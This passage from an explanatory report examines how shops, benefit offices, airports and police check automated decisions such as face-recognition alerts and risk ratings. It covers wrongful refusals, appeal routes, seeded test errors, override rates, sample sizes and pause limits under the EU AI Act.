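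An alert should expire after about five minutes unless someone sees the person on camera and renews it. The shop will lose track of some barred people this way, but staff will have fewer chances to mistake someone else for one of them.

One employee should then speak to the person quietly, away from the tills. Rajah compared his experience to a trial in the supermarket aisle, and Indge said being surrounded by guards was frightening. If the watchlist entry mentions violence, a colleague can stay within sight without joining the conversation.

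The employee should say that there has been an alert and that it may be wrong. The employee should also give the type, date and place of the incident, so that an innocent person can answer the allegation. In April 2025, staff at B&M, a discount chain, told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. Camera footage confirmed that he had paid for the one £7 packet of cat treats he bought on that visit, SmarterArticles reports. The employee should not name the listed person, because that would reveal an allegation about one customer to another.

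Other proof of identity may not settle whether a customer is the person on the watchlist. A driving licence is strong evidence if the watchlist contains the offender's name. If the shop has only a picture of an unknown thief, the licence can't show that the customer is a different person. He might have a receipt or a loyalty account record that places him elsewhere at the time of the theft. Otherwise, a second employee who has not heard the first one's conclusion should compare the pictures again. Having no identification should not count against him, since many people go shopping without it.

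Staff should choose the mildest response that deals with the risk:

| Response | Harm if it is the wrong person | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Watch from a distance | Little, if other customers do not notice | Suspected theft with no sign of danger |
| Offer help at the till | Mild embarrassment | Staff want a possible thief to know they are paying attention |
| Ask about the alert in private | Embarrassment and a few minutes' delay | Staff need to establish who the person is |
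| Refuse service or ask the person to leave | Humiliation, and perhaps no access to food or medicine | Staff have confirmed the identity and considered the reply |
| Call the police | Fear, and possibly force | Immediate danger, or an offence that staff have seen |

The managers could have let Arnold pay while they checked the alert. He had already scanned everything in his trolley, so the shop had little to lose.

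### Getting the mistake corrected

When Rajah asked why he had to leave, staff directed him to a poster about face recognition and told him to contact Facewatch. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that Facewatch said he was not on its database and that it had played no part in staff approaching him. He then had to go back to Sainsbury's, since only the shop could find out why its employees had chosen him.

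The shop should therefore be the first contact. It could give each refused person a slip with the time, the store, the alert number, the reason for the refusal and the phone number of a manager who can open the record. Posters are a poor substitute. TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper* points out that shoppers at East Dulwich have to scan a code with a smartphone to read the full information.

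An alert number would also spare most people from sending in identity documents. Rajah gave Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph to learn that it had no record of him. Facewatch treats such enquiries as formal requests for personal data, and told Asian Trader that the law requires it to verify who is asking. It says it deletes the documents immediately. Without an identity check, someone could send in a neighbour's photograph to find out whether a shop suspects the neighbour. But a manager investigating a removal at ten past two can look up the alert without seeing anyone's passport.

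The manager also needs a deadline. Sainsbury's contacted Arnold the day after it removed him but took ten days to apologise to Indge, who spent several days seeking answers from both companies. Facewatch keeps pictures of detected faces for up to seven days, so some of the evidence may have been deleted by then. A complaint should suspend the ban and stop the relevant pictures from being deleted on the same day. Three working days would be reasonable for a full answer, since the investigation usually involves one alert and a few minutes of footage.

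Someone who took no part in the removal should review it. That person should compare the pictures before reading the first employee's explanation.

The remedy then depends on what went wrong:

| Mistake | What the provider's records show | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approached the wrong person | Possibly nothing about the person refused | The shop cancels the ban in writing and tells every branch that knew of it |
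| A shop listed an innocent person | An entry with that person's face | The list owner deletes the entry, and every shop that received it confirms the deletion |
| The software made a false match | An alert linked to someone else's entry | The list owner replaces or removes the picture, or the deployer raises the threshold |
| Someone acted on a cancelled alert | An alert marked as cancelled | The deployer changes how cancellations reach staff |

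A shared watchlist makes a wrong entry harder to correct. Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone* (2025) describes a 64-year-old woman, whom it calls Anna, accused by staff at the discount chain Home Bargains of stealing paracetamol worth 39 pence. The campaign group says Facewatch linked her face to a theft alert without checking the shop's claim, and that such entries apply to all shops in the area using its system. Anna complained to the data protection regulator about both companies. If only the original shop removed her entry, she could still set off an alert in another shop. According to TechRadar, a formal data request does not guarantee removal either.

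Facewatch told TechRadar that it takes responsibility for its technology and processes, while retailers are responsible for how their staff treat customers. It said legal liability depends on the facts of each case, and that after a false alert it works with the retailer to find out what happened. This division is sensible between two companies, but the refused person still doesn't know which of them will correct the mistake. Neither Facewatch nor Sainsbury's sent anyone to the October meeting in Parliament. Facewatch said it was concerned about the event's balance and had offered to answer questions afterwards.

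The usual compensation has been a voucher: £25 for Long, £75 for Rajah and £150 each for Arnold, Sinkevych and Indge. Long and Sinkevych declined theirs, and Arnold gave his to a food bank. A voucher is of little use to someone who no longer wants to enter the shop. It would be more useful to give them a written statement that they did nothing wrong, return any confiscated shopping, and pay them for the time and expense of clearing their name.

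### The cost of waiting for a reviewer

Waiting for a decision can do much of the same harm as a refusal. Roney Lima do Nascimento, in *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, describes slower processing for people whose cases the software can't classify, such as those with variable incomes or non-standard addresses. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens, but simple arithmetic shows how an office could miss these delays.

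Suppose a benefit office takes 10 days to decide each claim. It then introduces software that settles 80 per cent of claims in one day, while the other 20 per cent wait 25 days for a caseworker. The average wait falls from 10 days to 5.8 and the median to one, but a fifth of claimants wait two and a half times as long as before. Do Nascimento recommends that offices also report the 90th percentile, which here is 25 days, and the age of the oldest unresolved case.

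He also proposes a maximum queue age. The wait for a new case is roughly

waiting time = open cases ÷ cases reviewed per day

If the software refers 60 claims a day and caseworkers can review 50, the queue grows by ten claims each working day. After 25 working days, 250 claims are waiting, or five days' work. An office with a five-day limit would then have to add caseworkers, refer fewer claims or pause the software. Referring fewer claims is safe only if the software correctly approves the ones it no longer refers. If it refuses them instead, the queue gets shorter, but those claimants are refused without a caseworker reviewing their claims.

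The safe-hold rule, as do Nascimento calls it, normally pauses adverse consequences until the review takes place. A claimant would not lose a benefit or miss a legal deadline just because the system was uncertain. New claimants have no existing payment to continue, so the office would have to make a provisional one. Paying 250 claimants £100 each for the week they wait would cost £25,000. If nine in ten turned out to be entitled, £2,500 would have gone to people who were not, and the office could try to recover it. Without provisional payments, 225 entitled people would go a week without money, which would be much harder for them than losing up to £2,500 would be for the office.

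A shop can apply the same rule by letting a customer keep shopping while staff check an alert. If someone may have a gun, staff may have to act before the review ends, and do Nascimento allows exceptions for public safety. In Baltimore County, however, the reviewers had finished long before the police arrived.

A border agency can't admit a traveller just because nobody is free to check a passport, so it has to keep an officer close to the gates. Biometric Update's *HID makes the case for airport biometrics built for real-world conditions* describes a traveller in Indonesia whose T-shirt had David Bowie's face on it. He tried the automated gates five times, and the screen still told him to consult an official, but he couldn't find one. A manager at HID, which sells airport face-recognition equipment, argued that the gates had worked correctly because the rules forbid two faces to pass as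 one. That rule helps stop two people going through together, but an officer has to deal with the exceptions.

### Declining a face scan

At US airports, travellers can decline the face scan that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to check their identity. A passenger opts out by telling the officer at the start of the security line, and the officer asks for an identity document and boarding pass instead, according to Engadget's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*. Officers often do not mention this choice, and the signs can be small, badly placed or missing.

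Engadget cites a 2025 report by the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI. In the report, 99 per cent of the travellers interviewed said staff had not told them they could opt out, and 67 per cent reported negative treatment for opting out, including verbal abuse, public shaming and what they perceived as extra scrutiny. Travellers who speak to a campaign group may have had worse experiences than most, so these percentages may not hold for all passengers. Engadget's writer has opted out on every flight since the scans began without any trouble, but he notes that he is a white-passing man born in the United States, and others may fare differently.

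An airport that wants passengers to have a real choice should have officers tell them they can decline the scan before the camera takes a picture. It should also check whether passengers who decline wait longer or are searched more often than those who accept. If declining means a much longer queue or a hostile officer, many passengers will accept the scan only to avoid trouble.

Travellers can opt out of an identity check because an officer can compare them with the document instead, but an opt-out would defeat a watchlist search because the people on the list would be the most likely to use it. When TechRadar's reporter asked to opt out at the East Dulwich Sainsbury's, his only option was to shop elsewhere, and the cameras had probably scanned him by then. A shop can at least put its notice where people will read it before they reach the camera. If it is the only shop or pharmacy within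 reach, it should also tell staff to watch or serve the person after an alert, and to ask them to leave only if there is a threat to safety.

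## Testing the review before opening and checking it in use

The venue with 20,000 visitors a day hopes that its two reviewers will reject most of the day's 20 false alerts, so that stewards stop only two or three innocent visitors. That estimate combines laboratory results with assumptions about how often both reviewers make the same mistake. The venue can replace the estimate with a measurement before opening, and has to measure again afterwards because its staff, pictures and software will change.

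### Comparing people, machine and both

The test compares three arrangements on the same set of cases with known answers: the machine alone, reviewers who don't see its output, and reviewers who use the real screen. For the venue, "machine alone" means stopping everyone who sets off an alert. Nobody should judge the same pair of faces twice, so half the reviewers judge the first half of the set unaided and the second half with the machine, and the others do the reverse.

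Face checks can be tested with photographs of consenting volunteers, whose identities are known. A benefit office can use closed claims, but it shouldn't treat the original decisions as the correct answers, because the test would then reward caseworkers for repeating old mistakes. Experienced staff should decide these claims again, with all the documents and without seeing the AI score or the first decision.

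The test should have the same mix of right and wrong outputs that reviewers will see at work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. At the venue, about two thirds of alerts are false. Where only one alert in 32 is wrong, as in Western Australia, a test needs 3,200 alerts to include 100 wrong ones. At 50 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 44 hours, or about four and a half hours for each of ten reviewers. During the test, reviewers should work at the pace of the busiest hour, with the usual interruptions.

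Suppose the venue tests 290 alerts, equal to ten days' work, and counts a wrongful stop as three times as bad as letting a listed person in. The results below are invented:

| Arrangement | False alerts confirmed, of 200 | True alerts rejected, of 90 | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 200 | 0 | 600 |
| Reviewers without its output | 50 | 18 | 168 |
| Reviewers with its output | 70 | 12 | 222 |

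Here the review prevents most of the harm, but reviewers do better when they can't see the machine's answer. The venue should hide the answer until reviewers have made their own judgment, and then test the new screen.

The venue should not launch the system if reviewers working with the machine cause at least as much weighted harm as the machine alone, because the review then does not reduce harm overall. It also should not launch if more false alerts get past the reviewers than it decided in advance to accept. A system that fails for either reason needs a better screen, a different threshold or different staff before another test. If it keeps failing, the venue should not use it.

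### Why override rates mislead

Many offices judge their review by how often staff override the software, but that rate doesn't show whether the overrides are correct. Suppose software recommends stopping 10,000 benefit payments, and 200 of those recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers also override 200 recommendations, but only 50 of those are wrong ones. The other 150 errors remain, and caseworkers have overturned 150 correct recommendations. The office ends up with 300 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if it had followed the software every time.

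The same override rate of 2 per cent can accompany very different results:

| Overrides that fall on wrong outputs | Errors left | Right outputs overturned | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 50 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 4, as expected if staff choose at random | 196 | 196 | 392 |

If both kinds of mistake count equally, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. If wrongly stopping a payment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing one, the overrides of the caseworkers with 50 good ones prevent only as much harm as they cause.

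Those caseworkers review with some care, since they override 25 per cent of wrong recommendations and only 1.5 per cent of right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing error detection this way, with the signal detection measures that psychologists apply to face matching. Sensitivity here is how well reviewers tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones.

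The caseworkers' sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5, slightly better than that of the volunteers who matched difficult faces without a machine's verdict. They still increase the number of wrong decisions because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, even the best threshold for overriding would leave about 198 wrong decisions, hardly fewer than the machine's 200. Telling caseworkers to override more or less often therefore can't make the review worthwhile. They need better evidence, such as payslips or a call to the employer.

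Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and list reasons a reviewer may miss a cue, including a poor interface, too little time and gaps in training. A deployer can look for the cause by showing reviewers their missed errors again, with more time or a clearer picture. If they then catch the errors, the working conditions were probably at fault.

### The 95 per cent figure for VioGén

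VioGén is a Spanish police system that estimates the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. An officer answers a questionnaire, the software assigns one of five risk levels, and the level determines how much protection the woman receives. The EDPS writes that an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, and says this raises questions about whether they exercised independent judgement.

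The figure is older than that description suggests. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took it from a 2014 publication, but the questionnaire in use during the audit dated from 2019. Eticas had no access to the system's data, so it could not measure the rate itself.

Officers may agree with 95 per cent of ratings whether the review is good or very bad. If 5 per cent of the ratings were too low and officers raised exactly those, the review worked perfectly. If 20 per cent were too low, officers left at least three quarters of those errors in place. Under the rules that Eticas describes, officers can raise a rating but never lower it. This protects women from an officer who plays down the danger, but it also means that the override rate can't show when officers think a rating is too high.

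Individual cases are a reason to investigate, but they don't show how often errors occur. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated low risk in Madrid in 2022. Police accepted the rating and gave her no further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. An investigator would need to find out whether the officer had evidence that justified a higher rating. The same article credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall.

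Later outcomes are also hard to interpret, because protection changes them. If police protect a woman rated as high risk and no attack follows, either the rating was wrong or the protection worked. Eticas cites researchers who point out that legal and ethical reasons rule out withholding protection from a control group.

A safer test would give trained officers a sample of closed files without the ratings and compare their judgements with those of officers who saw the ratings. This would measure how much the ratings influence officers, but not which judgements are right. The test would need the interior ministry's cooperation. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that in 2018 the ministry did not approve Eticas' offer of a free, confidential internal audit.

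### Threat Image Projection

Airports insert pictures of bombs, guns and knives into images of real bags as seeded errors. The system that inserts them, Threat Image Projection (TIP), measures how well screeners search by recording whether they find or miss each planted item. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it, so nobody searches a passenger because of a planted picture. If it was not, staff examine the bag.

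Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They examined how many items a screener must see before the score depends more on ability than on luck. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them. It reached 0.7 after about 100 items, as long as screeners found fewer than 90 per cent on average. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups.

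A higher standard applies where a low score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Screeners needed an average of 214 items for a reliability of 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The gain from a longer test follows a standard formula:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to about 0.82.

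The number of items needed to reach 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years. Average scores had risen, which left less room for screeners' scores to differ. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored pictures, and the data can't separate the two. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy items when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

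Screeners' scores on planted pictures (TIP) also overstate how well they detect real items. When auditors carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners found 79 per cent of them on average, less than their TIP scores would suggest. But screeners with higher TIP scores did better in these covert tests too, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners or following a trend. Covert tests are still necessary, partly because they cover bag searches and pat-downs as well.

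One reason for the gap may be that some planted items look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners judged that 34 per cent of a sample of TIP images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then measured how much the flaws helped 83 other screeners. Items lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, but without that clue the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

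A more serious problem with TIP is that the system at this airport did not record usable data on false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have earned a perfect score. Any similar test at a gate should therefore mix correct outputs with the wrong ones.

### Seeded errors for faces and files

The software did not match the decoys on the venue's screen, so they can't serve as seeded errors. The venue could ask its provider for false matches made from photographs of consenting volunteers, and add true matches that pair two photographs of the same volunteer. It should retake some of the pictures with its own entrance camera, or reviewers will recognise a test by its lighting.

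A seeded pair must never lead to action against a visitor. The software should intercept the reviewer's answer so that nothing reaches the stewards, and tell the reviewer immediately that the pair was a test. If a real alert arrives, it should replace the test on the screen. Seeded pairs should still appear in busy hours, because a catch rate measured only in quiet hours would be too high.

For a benefit office, a seed is a fictional claim with a deliberately wrong recommendation, built from a closed file with the identifying details changed. One might contain an employer's record for someone else with the same name. The claim should be in a test account that can't stop a payment or send a letter, with a colleague ready to answer if the caseworker calls the "employer". Planting a wrong score in a real person's file is unacceptable, because a caseworker who missed it could leave that person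 without rent money.

Seeds can also test for unfair treatment, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. An office might decide that a claimant's name should make no difference. It could then give some caseworkers a fictional claim with a Dutch name and others the same claim with a Turkish name, and compare how often each group questions the score.

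If the venue replaces two of each day's decoys with seeded false matches, each reviewer will see 100 seeds in 50 days. A caseworker who handles about 50 files a day, one of them seeded, will take about five months to see 100. A supermarket with one alert every three days can't hide seeds among its alerts, so its guards would need separate test sessions. They will probably be more attentive in those sessions than on the shop floor, so the supermarket should treat their scores as a best case.

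### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 60 and 78 per cent. The usual 95 per cent range is

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96. The range narrows slowly as the number of seeds grows:

| Seeds caught | Probable true rate | False alerts that pass one reviewer, of 20 a day |
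|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% | 3 to 10 |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% | 4 to 8 |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% | 5 to 7 |

A venue should plan with the lower end of the range. If its threshold depends on reviewers catching at least half of false matches, they need to catch at least 60 of 100 seeds before opening, so that the whole range is above 50 per cent.

Small samples are especially misleading when managers compare individuals. If ten reviewers all have a true catch rate of 70 per cent and each sees 20 seeds, the lowest scorer will typically catch about 11 and the highest about 17 by chance alone. Reliably telling a reviewer who catches 70 per cent from one who catches 80 per cent takes about 300 seeds each.

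A venue also needs enough seeds for each demographic group. If it divides 100 seeds equally between five groups, each has only 20, too few to notice that reviewers catch far fewer false matches in one of them. It should use at least 100 per group, even for groups that make up a small share of visitors. It can combine the reviewers' results for this purpose, as long as each reviewer sees a similar mix.

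### Cases that raised no alert

Reviewing alerts can't reveal whom the software missed. The venue can put consenting employees on a test watchlist, have them walk in at different times and count how many set off an alert. The group should include people of different skin tones and ages, and some wearing hats or glasses.

A benefit office can have caseworkers decide a random sample of automatic approvals again. If they find no mistakes among 300, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (roughly three divided by the sample size), or 100 wrong approvals in 10,000.

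The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The office must then allow for the unequal sampling when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose it checks 100 of 1,000 low-confidence approvals and finds five mistakes, and checks 90 of the other 9,000 approvals and finds one. Scaled up, that is about 50 mistakes in the first group and 100 in the second, or 1.5 per cent of all approvals. Simply dividing six mistakes by 190 checks would give 3.2 per cent.

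When the office finds a faulty rule or record in a sample, it should search all its past decisions for the same fault and correct any other cases affected.

### Shadow running and the queue

In a shadow run, the software processes live cases while staff decide them as usual, without seeing its output. Someone with access to all the evidence then examines the cases where the software and the staff disagreed, plus a sample where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. A shadow run of facial recognition still scans real visitors, so the deployer needs a legal basis for it even if nobody acts on the alerts.

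Do Nascimento proposes a 30-day audit of the review queue before launch, using past or shadow cases. The office compares the number of cases the software would refer each day with the number reviewers can handle, and measures waiting times and how often reviewers reverse the software's result. It uses these results to limit how long a case may wait in the queue. After launch, he would also track people who withdraw, stop responding or come back with the same problem, because otherwise an office could count a claimant who gave up as a closed case.

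The audit should separate different kinds of human review. A system in the Spanish province of Gipuzkoa routes incoming documents automatically when its confidence is high and sends them through the old manual process when it is low. When confidence is in between, an officer approves the proposed route with one click. This middle group most needs seeded errors, because the officer can clear these documents fastest by agreeing.

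### What to log and when to pause

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists audit trails of a system's actions and decisions among the ways to verify human oversight. A record that says only "match confirmed" is of little use. For each case, the deployer should log:

- the output, the score, the threshold and the software version;
- when the reviewer opened the case and when he or she answered;
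- the reviewer's answer before and after seeing the output, and the evidence that settled it;
- what staff then did, and any later complaint or correction;
- whether the case was a seed.

The log should also record the number of alerts and reviewers in each hour, so that an investigator can tell whether a mistake came from carelessness or overload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. A deployer with similar records could use them to decide how long reviewers stay at the screen in one turn.

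It should fix its limits before opening, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad month. The figures below suit a venue that relies on reviewers to catch half of false matches and accepts one wrongful refusal a month, and a benefit office with a five-day limit on waiting:

| Measure | Investigate | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded false matches caught, latest 100 | 41 to 59 | 40 or fewer |
| Confirmed wrongful refusals | Every one | Four in a month |
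| False alerts caused by one watchlist picture | Two in a month | Three in a month: suspend that picture |
| Oldest claim awaiting review | Four days | More than five days |
| New software version or threshold | – | Until reviewers have passed the test again |

If reviewers catch 40 errors out of 100, the probable range for their true catch rate lies entirely below half, though its upper end is close to half. If wrongful refusals truly average one a month, four or more will occur by chance in only about one month in 50. The real number of wrongful refusals is probably higher than the confirmed number, because many people leave without complaining.

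During a pause, the venue's stewards go back to working without alerts, and the benefit office keeps paying claimants. The person who can order the pause should not have targets that depend on the system running. Before restarting the system, the deployer should change one thing at a time where it safely can. Foodstuffs changed its threshold and several other rules together and could not tell which change had helped.

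### A legal duty to test

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the checks on high-risk systems. Such a trial would randomly assign reviewers a safeguard or none and compare their results. The writer also wanted the law to acknowledge that oversight may not always work, and to bar any system whose biases reviewers could not prevent. The piece cites an experiment by the writer's own team in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

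Article 14 contains no such requirement. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. Only an experiment can measure whether reviewers catch errors, but experiments need time and people trained in research methods, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments, for example after each software update or change of staff.

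These costs weigh most on small businesses. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and its owner could justify it afterwards as the best possible. They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. For systems that can lead to a refusal, a test of reviewers should be compulsory even when the checklist looks good, because their ability to catch errors matters most. The test would also supply the evidence that Green wants from governments in advance.

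Running the test need not be expensive, since a reviewer can judge 100 seeded pairs, at 50 seconds each, in less than an hour and a half. Preparing the pairs and analysing the results costs more, but a provider or trade association could do most of that work once for many shops. Each shop would still have to test its own guards, using some pictures from its own cameras. Full randomised trials make more sense for providers and national agencies, which can spread the cost over many sites.

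Staff have good reason to object if seeded errors become a way to punish them. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, and EU rules require extra training for those below a set score. A reviewer whose job depends on the score may start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of a wrong match. If managers count only missed errors, the safest response for a reviewer is to reject nearly every alert, including true ones.

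A deployer should tell reviewers that it uses seeds, score their answers both when the AI's output is right and when it is wrong, and let them see their own results. Team results are enough for setting thresholds and staffing levels. Individual results can guide training after about 100 seeds. A manager should wait for at least 200 before letting a low score affect a reviewer's job, and should first check whether that reviewer had worse pictures or busier shifts than the others.
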